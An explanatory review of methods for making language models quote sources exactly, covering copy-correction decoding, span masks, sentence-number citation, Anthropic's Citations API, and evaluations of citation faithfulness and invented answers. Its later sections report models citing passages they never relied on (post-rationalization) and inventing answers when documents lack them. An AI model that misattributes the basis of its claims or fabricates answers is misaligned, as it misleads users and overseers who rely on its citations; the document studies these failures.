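Essentially all of the improvement in accuracy comes from the correction. Without it, a margin above zero only means that the source token is already the model's first choice, and exact match stayed within half a point of the original models' scores. Simple rules did little better. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on contracts, articles and code from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the learned correction raised it to 72.9%.

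The proposals make generation faster because the software can accept many tokens at once. Average speed rose from 59 to 901 tokens per second, but the long random keys inflate that figure. In vLLM and SGLang, two widely used systems for running models, CopyGen made Qwen3-8B about three times as fast on contracts, articles and code, but only about 1.2 times on code alone.

CopyGen also depends on training for the task. The researchers trained it separately for each one, and then tested how well it carried over by training on two of the three realistic tasks and testing on the third:

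| Model and test task | Original model | CopyGen trained on other tasks | CopyGen trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, contracts | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, articles | 77.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 80.4 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Ministral-8B, contracts | 19.2 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| Ministral-8B, articles | 41.4 | 69.0 | 88.3 |
| Ministral-8B, code | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.5 |

Some of what the networks learn is general, but a developer can't rely on it for a new kind of document. Rewording the prompt mattered less, and CopyGen still raised Qwen3-8B's average by 13 points across nine variants of wording and output format.

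Unlike a token mask, CopyGen doesn't guarantee anything about the output. The model writes at least the first five tokens of a passage without help, and the trigger can return it to ordinary writing at any step. The correction can't exceed 8, so the model still picks a wrong token if its lead is large enough. Ministral-8B with CopyGen copied all 250 random keys correctly, but a system that fails on 1% of keys would also get all 250 right about one time in twelve.

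### Source masks and JSON strings

Zhang and colleagues also tested a mask that allows only "source-consistent continuations". They modeled it on PICARD, a 2021 decoder that keeps database queries syntactically valid. With this mask, exact match averaged 51.6%, almost the same as with no mask, and was zero on contracts.

The contracts task asks for clauses inside JSON strings, which can't contain a bare line break or quotation mark. The model has to write these as `\n` and `\"`, which is called escaping. Suppose the source has these two lines:

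```
10.4. Opening.
The bridge, or "Span", opened in 1932.
```

The correct JSON is:

```
{"clause": "10.4. Opening.\nThe bridge, or \"Span\", opened in 1932."}
```

The backslashes that JSON escaping adds don't occur in the source, so a mask that compares the output with the source forbids them. It also forbids the braces and field name if it applies to the whole output. A developer could avoid both problems by using a schema for the JSON and, inside the string, a span constraint built from an escaped copy of the document. That constraint must not let a quotation start or end between a backslash and the character after it. To check the result, software should parse the JSON and then search for the parsed string in the original document.

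Escaping probably hampers CopyGen too. An escaped line break interrupts the match between output and source, so the model has to generate five more matching tokens before CopyGen can help again. This may be one reason its gain on contracts was small.

The mask left the average on random keys unchanged at 54.5%, even though a true span constraint would block any changed character. Either most of the failures were keys that ended too early, or the mask was looser than a span constraint.

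The researchers tried an even simpler rule, which finds the longest match and copies whatever follows it. It scored zero on contracts and random keys and 12.4% on articles, but 92.9% on code. This rule and the mask, which scored 89.4% on code, both beat CopyGen's 82.7% there because CopyGen reached only 55.0% with Qwen3-4B. With the two larger models, CopyGen scored 96.5% on code, and neither rule did better. CopySpan, a trained network that copies whole spans, averaged 32.1% over the four tasks.

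### Larger models

The appendix reports exact match for three models that the researchers used through their developers' services:

| Task | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 33.3 | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| Articles | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Code | 65.5 | 90.8 | 97.4 |
| Random keys | 81.2 | 78.4 | 99.2 |
| Average | 65.0 | 72.8 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro copied almost every random key, where it only had to reproduce the whole text. It did much worse on articles, where it also had to decide how much text to copy to answer the question. Some of its errors there may be reasonable disagreements with the reference answers. The fine-tuned small models did better on average, but they had been trained on hundreds of examples of where such answers end.

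The study describes all three as frontier models, but GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are small models from 2025. The researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

### Text that repeats itself

Stronger models still have trouble stopping at the right point when the source is repetitive. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of up to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they sometimes stopped early or wrote far too much. For example, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

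An induction head finds its place in the source by matching recent text, which doesn't work when the source repeats one token many times. One OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 identical tokens, so the recent text looks the same after 40 tokens as after 75. To stop correctly, the model has to track how far it has copied.

Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers can't copy a long run of one repeated token and stop at the right point. The proof covers models with limited numerical precision in which position affects only the attention scores and has the same effect at all large distances. After enough repetitions, one more doesn't change these models' logits, so a model that correctly writes the last repetition will then write another.

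The proof does not cover most current models, which encode position using a method called RoPE. But small RoPE models that the researchers trained to copy had the same difficulty. At about 2,000 letters, they copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings of a single repeated letter.

Partial repetition also causes errors. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated blocks of 4 to 10 tokens to make 1,000-token strings, then changed some tokens at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained identical. The models also made errors in a more realistic task, converting lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python. Many of these measurements followed regular waves, so the same stretches of numbers recurred.

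Logs, tables and test code often repeat text this much, but ordinary prose rarely does. In the CopyGen benchmark's sample code question, for example, the requested block contains the line `"type": "int_parsing",` twice.

A span constraint would have stopped Qwen3.5 after 300 b's, because the source has no run longer than that. But it would have let the model stop at 299. When the task is to copy an entire text, software can prevent both errors by forbidding the end token until the copy is complete, as the method in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* does. The same rule would work for a shorter passage if the software knew where that passage started and ended.

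## Having the model point and software paste

Quoted text doesn't have to pass through the model's output at all. Software can number the sentences of a document, ask the model for numbers, and copy the matching sentences from the original. With numbers, the bridge passage looks like this:

> [1] The bridge opened in 1932. [2] In May 1931 its deck was joined.

If the question is when the bridge opened, the possible outputs include these:

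| Model's output | What the software pastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge opened in 1932. | exact and right |
| 2 | In May 1931 its deck was joined. | exact, but the wrong event |
| 1–2 | both sentences | exact, but longer than necessary |
| 3 | nothing | no such sentence |

The pasted text is always verbatim because the model never writes it. The model has no chance to correct a typing error in the source, and it doesn't matter how a tokenizer divides "1932". If the quotation belongs in a JSON string, the software can do the escaping. A sentence's number takes only a few tokens, however long the sentence is, and it identifies one place in the document even if the same sentence occurs twice.

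Software can easily reject a number that isn't in the document, or prevent the model from generating one with a mask that allows only the document's numbers. There are far fewer of these numbers than there are spans in the document. Neither method detects a number that is in the document but is the wrong choice.

The size of the unit can also cause trouble. Sentence 1 is too long for a user who wants only "1932", and sentence 2 is too short to stand alone because "its" refers to the bridge in sentence 1. Fixed-length units are usually worse. *LongCite* (2024) compared sentences with 128-token chunks and preferred sentences, because chunks often cut sentences off partway.

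### Why the numbers must be in the text

Models are poor at pointing to places in a text that have no visible number. Semin and colleagues asked four models to mark spans by giving the positions of their first and last characters. In one Czech sentence, a model's span started in the middle of one word and ended after the first letter of another. Models learn only indirectly how many characters each token contains, so the researchers call such positions "informed guesses".

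They then inserted each word's character position before it. This probably turns much of the task from counting into copying a nearby number, which models do well. The table gives F1 for Llama 3.3 70B on two tasks. The first was to find names. The second was to find particular occurrences of a pattern in random words, where the same string could appear several times.

| Method | Names | Repeated patterns |
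|---|---|---|
| Positions, no numbers in the text | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Positions, numbers in the text | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Writing out the span | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Writing out the span and which occurrence it is | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Even when the text was numbered, pointing was worse than copying if the spans were mostly unique. Semin and colleagues suggest that numbers scattered through a text make the text harder for the model to process. This fits the earlier result on code edits, where a small model located changes better by copying lines than by giving line numbers. Numbering whole sentences interrupts the text less, but Semin and colleagues did not test it.

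In *Adapting Pre-trained Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, Mallick, Nayak and Bhattacharya (2023) trained BART to output numbers that mark where the answer is in the text. They numbered sentences for tasks with long answers and tokens for tasks with short ones. BART then produced either a full list, such as "1 4 5 7", or the first and last number of each span, which for the same answer is "1 1 4 5 7 7". BART is an encoder-decoder model, so the results may not carry over to decoder-only models.

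If every token were numbered, the output "5 5" would select "1932" from the bridge passage, just as a reader model that predicts start and end positions does. But the numbers would lengthen the input, since the passage's 14 tokens would need 14 numbers. Mallick and colleagues name the added length as a drawback for long documents.

Fewer than 1% of the numbers BART produced were invalid. Software removed out-of-range numbers, dropped spans that ended before they started, and merged overlapping spans. Without numbers in the input, accuracy fell sharply, especially for short answers. The table gives F1 for the larger BART model when it listed every number.

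| Data set | Unit | Numbers in the input | No numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASHQA | sentence | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| WikiQA | sentence | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| MultiSpanQA | token | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| BioASQ 7b | token | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| BioASQ 8b | token | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Pointing also beat writing in most of the tests. The smaller BART model scored 0.49 on BioASQ 7b when it output numbers and 0.31 when it wrote the answers. On MultiSpanQA the two methods were about equal. The gap on sentence tasks is harder to interpret because software had to match the written answers to sentences by shared words.

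BART had less of an advantage over models that label each word or sentence. On MASHQA, the smaller BART model scored 0.68 and the best labelling model 0.67. On MultiSpanQA, a labelling model had the best exact-match F1, at 0.71 to BART's 0.68. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers shortened long documents to 1,024 tokens around the known answer. For MASHQA, this removed 67% of the sentences.

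### How often the numbers point to the wrong place

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests decoder-only models on questions about long documents. The model follows each statement in its answer with the numbers of the sentences meant to support it. GPT-4o then judges recall, which is how well the cited sentences support each statement, and precision, which is how many of the citations are relevant. Citation F1 combines the two.

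With one worked example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19.7 on citation F1, compared with 40.4 for Llama 3.1 70B and 65.6 for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on the *LongCite* training data raised the 8B model's score to 73.8. But its precision on HotpotQA was still 77.9%, so roughly a fifth of its citations there did not support the statement, even though software could have copied the cited sentences exactly.

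Chuang and colleagues improved the citations further without human labels. They calculated how much each citation contributed to the model's own statement. With r for the statement, C for the whole document and E for the cited sentences,

reward(E) = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E).

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone are enough to produce the statement. The second is low if the rest of the document is not. Suppose the model has written "The crossing opened in 1932", and the probabilities are as follows:

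| Cited sentences | P(r) with only these | P(r) without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −3.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 |

The reward clearly separates the right sentence from the wrong one, but it slightly favors citing both. To limit this, the researchers excluded citations longer than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence. When they used the reward to build training pairs, they also padded short citations in the rejected answers with random nearby sentences, so the model couldn't improve just by citing more.

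Choosing the best of ten sampled citations for each statement raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training on such choices raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. The reward measures where a statement came from, not whether it is true. If the model misread sentence 2 and wrote that the bridge opened in 1931, the reward would favor citing sentence 2, which would at least help a reader find the mistake.

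Newer models still point to the wrong evidence in harder documents. *CiteVQA* (2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDFs and scored each answer together with its evidence. The best model scored 76.0 and the leading open models scored below 25. Models often gave the right answer but cited the wrong part of the document.

### From deterministic quoting to Anthropic's Citations

In April 2024, the medical device developer Invetech described a way to use pointers with any language model. Invetech's *Deterministic Quoting* works as follows:

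1. Software divides the documents into paragraph-sized chunks and gives each one a unique reference, such as a document title and section number.
2. The model answers the question in its own words and quotes relevant chunks, each with its reference.
3. Software throws away the quoted text and keeps only the reference.
4. It looks up the reference and pastes the original chunk into a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, it marks the quotation as invalid.

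The text outside the blue boxes can still be false. In a test on 60 questions, the share of answers with invented content outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%. The share with a relevant quotation rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of only one answer, and the share that answered the question rose from 83% to 88%. The test suggests that pasting the quotations did not make the answers worse.

Anthropic launched a built-in version of this approach for its Claude models in January 2025. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, presented it as a simpler way to get the benefits of deterministic quoting, which otherwise requires complicated prompts and code.

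Anthropic's *Citations*, the feature's documentation, explains that software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences, and that Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Developers who want other units, for example for lists or transcripts, can supply their own. Claude writes its citations in a standard format, and software converts them into the cited text and its location. For the first sentence of the bridge passage, a citation would contain roughly this:

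```
{
  "type": "char_location",
  "cited_text": "The bridge opened in 1932. ",
  "document_index": 0,
  "start_char_index": 0,
  "end_char_index": 27
}
```

The software works out the location, so Claude doesn't have to count the 27 characters. Developers also don't pay for the cited text as output.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version omits this sentence but describes the same process. The guarantee meant that the cited text existed, not that it supported the claim.

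According to the November version, the interface does not guarantee a value or a citation for each field a developer requests. Anthropic therefore recommends asking for one line per field, with a citation for each, and then checking that every field has both a value and a citation. For the bridge passage, a developer might ask for one line with the year it opened and another with the date its deck was joined. A prompt that asks for only JSON may produce few or no citations. In May, a request that combined citations with an enforced JSON schema returned an error, because citations have to appear between pieces of text and a strict schema leaves no room for them.

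The guarantee also doesn't cover Claude's own sentences. In Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a tutorial the company has since updated, a customer asks about a tracking number. The source begins "Once your order ships", but Claude's answer moves that phrase to the end of the sentence. The exact wording appears only in the attached citation, so an application that shows the answer without the citations shows no text that is guaranteed to match the source.

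With PDFs, the citation matches the text that software extracted, which may differ from the printed page. In the tutorial's example, the word "self-improvement" breaks across two lines, and the citation has an invisible control character in place of the hyphen, so the tutorial displays "selfimprovement". A string search of the extracted text would still find an exact match for the citation.

Most evidence about how well the feature chooses citations comes from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom systems in internal tests, but gave few details. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said that invented sources and formatting errors had fallen from 10% to 0%. Pasting text from valid pointers should produce roughly that drop even if the citations are irrelevant.

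### Selecting text without a generating model

If software does the copying, the component that selects the text doesn't have to be able to write. In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) compared two selectors in VerbatimRAG, a system that answers questions from supplied documents, in this case patient records. One was Gemma 3 27B, a language model. The other was a small encoder, trained on examples that Gemma had written, that classified each sentence as relevant or not. Gemma then wrote a template for the answer, and software filled it with the selected sentences.

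Gemma and the encoder selected sentences almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.61. The encoder found more of the relevant sentences but also included more irrelevant ones. In the final test, the complete systems scored 42.01% and 41.85%.

Pasted text stays verbatim only if no model edits it afterwards. The contest limited answers to 75 words, and Gemma rewrote any that were too long. In one example, the filled template contained three full sentences about an operation. Gemma shortened the second and replaced the third with a bare reference number.

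In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied VerbatimRAG to more than 110,000 research papers on language processing. To test its selectors, they had a language model write questions about randomly chosen sections, then shorten the questions into queries like those a person might type. A search engine found five sections for each query. The researchers then marked the relevant sections and, within those, the passages that best answered the query.

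This was difficult even for specialists. For one query about parsing, they marked 2% of one section (a single sentence) and 76% of another. They annotated only 20 queries, which gave 100 query-section pairs. In 53 of these, the section contained nothing relevant.

The best selector was an encoder with 150 million parameters that labels each token as evidence or not. It was trained on about 21,000 pairs labelled by Qwen 3.6 35B. The next table compares it with language models that had to write out the relevant passages. Precision is the share of selected words that the researchers had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the model selected.

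| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on these papers | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, the encoder's teacher | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select more | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Encoder trained on several kinds of text | 63.0 | 36.6 | 46.3 |

The specialized encoder did better mainly because it more often selected nothing. It returned no text for 60 of the 100 sections, compared with 35 for the Mistral model in the table. This matters when software pastes whatever the selector returns, because an irrelevant passage looks as authentic as a relevant one.

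The encoder's lead of five points is weak evidence that encoders select better in general. It comes from 20 queries, and the researchers reported the encoder's results at the cutoff that scored best on those same queries. The version of the encoder trained on several kinds of text scored below GLM-5. The encoder was also worse at placing boundaries, with 27% of its spans entirely within a marked passage, compared with 53% for GLM-5. The researchers did not test the strongest closed models or ask any language model to answer with sentence numbers.

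Still, language models have no clear advantage at selecting text over a smaller model with suitable training data. An encoder trained on similar questions also beat the language models in the CHyD study, though language models did better in the contest on financial reports. Language models can also handle a new kind of document without training, and they wrote or labelled the examples that both VerbatimRAG encoders learned from. For a large collection with one kind of question, it probably makes sense to have a language model label training data once and then use a small encoder to select the text. For varied questions about unfamiliar documents, a language model that outputs sentence numbers is more practical.

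## What a verbatim quotation leaves unproved

A token mask, a string search and a pasted passage each establish that certain words occur in the source. Readers usually take a quotation to mean that the source as a whole also supports what they have been told. In each of these invented examples, the copied words are exact, but the reader still comes away with a false belief.

| Problem | Source | What the user sees | What the user concludes |
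|---|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | The committee did not find that the drug was safe. | "the drug was safe" | The committee approved the drug. |
| Lost referent | Reed designed the bridge. Marsh supplied the steel, and in 1934 he went to prison. | Asked about Reed: "in 1934 he went to prison" | Reed went to prison. |
| False sequence | The crane collapsed in March. Nobody was hurt. In May two workers died of influenza. | "The crane collapsed in March." "two workers died" | The collapse killed two workers. |
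| Omission | The bridge opened in 1932. It closed the next day and reopened in 1935. | "The bridge opened in 1932." | Traffic used the bridge from 1932 on. |
| Overstatement in free text | The bridge opened in 1932. | It was the longest in the country when it "opened in 1932". | The source confirms the record. |
| Wrong source | The bridge opened in 1932. (It opened in 1923.) | "The bridge opened in 1932." | The date is right. |

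The first three examples each quote only part of a sentence, so a rule that allowed only whole sentences would have prevented them, but not the other three. The study of clinical answers found that overstatement is common even among strong models.

Errors in a source can also start with another model. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes through teams of AI agents that research a question and write a report. In one case, an agent's notes cited a document about pension funds for statistics it did not support. A second agent copied the figures and the citation word for word into the report. Because the report matched the notes, only checking the notes against the original document could reveal the problem.

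### Whole sentences out of context

Copying whole sentences can still change their meaning, because sentences depend on one another. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) provides the main evidence, from a study of software that summarizes articles by copying parts of them. One article in the study reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash, and that an Indian army team therefore plans a clean-up. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and then the one about the clean-up, which begins "That's why". In the summary, the team seems to be going because most climbers fail.

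Another system copied pieces of sentences and placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit.

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,600 summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Four annotators, including two of the researchers, looked for five kinds of error. Two annotators labelled each summary. They resolved their disagreements on the first four kinds, but an error of the fifth kind counted only if both had marked it.

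| Error | What happens in the summary | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | "he" or "that" refers to something different than in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | "he" or "that" refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | a linking word or fragment attaches to the wrong neighbour | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | a sentence starts with "But" and nothing comes before it | 10.7% |
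| Other misleading information | the selection gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |

In all, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one error. Only the two "incorrect" kinds make a summary state something the article does not support, and at most 5% of summaries had either. Most of the other errors would confuse readers rather than mislead them.

The system that copied the first three sentences made the fewest errors, since the opening of a news article seldom depends on anything earlier. The two worst systems chose the text that overlapped most with a human-written summary. They were built to maximize the standard score of the time, which does not penalize a "he" with no antecedent.

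All 16 systems predate today's language models, which may choose more sensible sentences. But automatic checks for these errors were weak. The best of five existing measures had a correlation of 0.37 with the annotators' judgments, and a new measure designed to detect these errors reached 0.54. The new measure's test for incorrect coreference was right in 28 of the 32 cases it flagged, but it missed more than half of the cases that people had found. Software that replaced the misleading word with the name it stood for corrected 16 of the 28.

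After that repair, the sentence is no longer a verbatim copy. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) accepts the same loss when extracting evidence from fact-checking articles. It first copies sentences exactly, then gives a language model the whole article and has it rewrite each sentence to make sense on its own. A system could show the original beside the rewritten sentence so that readers can see what the model added.

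Not every missing referent needs repair. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that in fact-checking, missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. By that test, "its" in "In May 1931 its deck was joined" can stand if the document concerns only one bridge, but "The drug was safe" needs repair because the verdict could depend on which drug is meant.

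### Did the model use the passage it cites?

A quotation can be exact and relevant, and support the claim, although the model never relied on it. The model may have answered from memory and looked for a matching passage afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause it. (This is a different sense from calling an answer faithful because its context supports it.)

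One study tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer had trained to cite documents. The researchers took a few words from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to a different document, and asked the question again. When the words reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for them 12% of the time if it was a random document, and 57% of the time if it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before.

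*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control in which the model saw the same documents without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

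This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions about other web text. The control rate was zero because the model had not cited those passages before the change. For the same reason, a control would probably not have lowered the 57% much. The two studies used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the planted words did not reappear.

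They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for and give correct answers. None was significantly better, and one was worse by 3 points on the web text. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered passage because it contained the claim's words. The result is awkward for enforced quotation on either reading. "Heath Ledger plays the" appears verbatim in the cartoon's plot summary, so a mask would allow it and a string search would find it. Requiring longer quotations would make such accidental matches rarer.

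A possible explanation comes from van Dort and Heuss (2026). In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, they gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied internal vectors between the two runs to see which ones affected whether the model added a citation. The vector at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, and it seems to signal that the same name appears in the document. The vector at the answer was not among the most important. The model may therefore decide whether to cite partly by matching names, in parallel with working out the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and short documents with a single fact each.

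### Changing the facts in the source

A more direct test is to alter the facts in the source, as Basu and colleagues did with the Space Needle. If software replaces 1932 with 1962 throughout the passages about the bridge, a model that still answers "1932" used its memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applied this test to six models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 800 questions.

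Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. It also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when they moved it by 2 to 5 years and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. In an earlier round, the researchers had left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year there, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

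In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's figure and the one from its training, with a warning that the source looked wrong, which is more useful than giving only one figure.

The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, although every passage now gave a different value. Abbas and colleagues then tried a common automatic check, in which a small model classifies whether a passage supports a claim. The check did no better than chance at separating these claims from claims drawn from the passages.

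Exact quotation would help here because it would show the reader the contradiction. Suppose a model claims that a bridge opened in "1932 [1]", but the cited passage gives a different year. With only the citation, the reader has to open the passage to find the error. If the model has to quote the passage, the reader sees "The bridge opened in 1962" next to the claim.

No such clue exists when the passage agrees with the model's memory. The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested compares the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but more than half of its warnings would still have been false alarms. It mostly detects claims the model could have made without the passages, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passage for 191 of 220 such claims.

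How the model found a passage may not matter much to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, because a passage that supports the claim is evidence for it either way. But a model that already has an answer may quote a passage that agrees with it and omit one that doesn't.

### When the source has no answer

A span constraint causes a more basic problem when the answer isn't in the text. Suppose a user asks who designed the bridge, and the only source is the bridge passage, which doesn't include the designer's name. Every span of the passage is a wrong answer, and if the constraint also rules out an empty output, the model has to give one.

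Suppose a user asks who designed the bridge, and the model gives "Unknown" a probability of 0.98 as its first word, "The" 0.01, "1932" 0.006 and "May" 0.004. Masking "Unknown" raises the others to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Greedy decoding then picks "The", and the only word that can follow is "bridge". The user gets the answer "The bridge", which is copied exactly from the source but doesn't answer the question.

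The simplest remedy is to allow one more output. In llguidance, it takes a small change to the grammar:

```
start: QUOTE | "NO ANSWER"
QUOTE: %regex { "substring_words": "The bridge opened in 1932. In May 1931 its deck was joined." }
```

The prompt should tell the model to use exactly this phrase. Otherwise, the model may begin a different one, such as "The passage does not say". The mask allows "The" as the start of a quotation, but then allows only words that follow "The" in the document, so the output becomes "The bridge". The phrase should also begin with a word that is unlikely to occur in the document. If the model outputs sentence numbers instead of quotations, the developer can reserve 0 for "no answer".

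A model that is allowed to refuse won't necessarily do so at the right times. In the tests of CHyD, models often answered questions when the text didn't contain the answer. Khan and Bhuyan told their four models to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. All four derived from the same base model and read the same passages, but their refusal rates on one set of questions ranged from 33% to 52%.

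Training can make refusals more reliable. A model fine-tuned only on passages that contain the answer learns to always give one. Developers can add questions whose passages lack the answer, with "no answer" as the target, as Nvidia did for its ChatQA models in 2024.

A third remedy is to score the best span with the model's original probabilities, as exact-extract does, and return nothing if the score is below a threshold. The score must not use the masked probabilities, which in the example give "The" about 50% even though the model had put only 2% on any word in the passage.

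A fixed threshold penalizes long answers, and it may reject a good answer if the model splits its probability between "1932" and "in 1932". Comparing the best span with the "no answer" option, as BERT's reader did, partly helps, since a hard question tends to lower the score of every span. Either way, developers need both answerable and unanswerable test questions to set the cutoff. A stricter cutoff prevents more false answers but also discards more correct ones.

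### How often models invent an answer

Two studies by one researcher measure how often models answer questions about things their documents do not mention. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced a test called RIKER. Software fills a database with invented people, companies and facts, then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Researchers therefore know in advance what the documents contain and omit.

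Some questions ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, and the only correct answer is "Unknown" or an equivalent. Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets, where the answer is "N/A". Any specific reply is made up, so no one has to judge the answers.

The first study tested 33 open-weight models. GLM-4.5 invented no answers at a context length of 32,000 tokens, but only about 11 questions tested for this, each asked eight times. In a follow-up with 600 such questions, it invented an answer 2.1% of the time.

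In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) expanded the test to 35 models and 172 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of these questions for which a model invented an answer, at three context lengths.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
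| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |

These are best-case results, because Roig reports each model at the temperature that produced the fewest invented answers. Even at the shortest length, the median model invented an answer about a quarter of the time.

All eleven models tested at all three context lengths invented more answers at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, and GLM 4.6 went from one of the better models to the worst. Among these eleven, the lowest rate of invented answers rose from 7.0% to 10.3%. The headline figures show a larger rise, from 1.2% to 10.3%, because GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at 32,000, was not tested at 200,000.

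Models that were good at finding facts could still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about a single document, and GLM 4.5 Air answered 91%. When asked about things that weren't in the text, Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. The two models would score about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

The study covers models available at the end of 2025 and none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so current rates may be much lower. But the models tested could output "Unknown". If decoding had forced them to copy a span from the text, with no way to decline, the rate would have been 100% for all of them.

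### Why exact quotations are still worth having

An exact quotation proves little, but it makes checking much easier. *Verifiable by Construction* starts from this point. Citations in medical systems often lead to a whole paper or a section of a guideline, which a busy clinician has no time to search for the relevant line. A short quotation puts that line next to the claim, and marked quotations sped up checking in the SEMQA study.

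Making a quotation easier to check helps only if someone checks it. *Verifiable by Construction* notes that many readers treat the presence of a citation as proof. Quotation marks may well strengthen that impression.

Some of the problems in the first table are easy to see from the quotation alone. A reader can tell that "opened in 1932" does not mention the bridge's length, and may wonder who a stray "he" refers to. But a reader can't see that a negation has been lost, because "the drug was safe" reads like a complete statement. An exact copy has an advantage over a paraphrase here, because software can find it in the document and show the full sentence with the ones before and after it. That context would reveal the missing "did not find", but not a contrary passage forty pages later or a date that the source got wrong.
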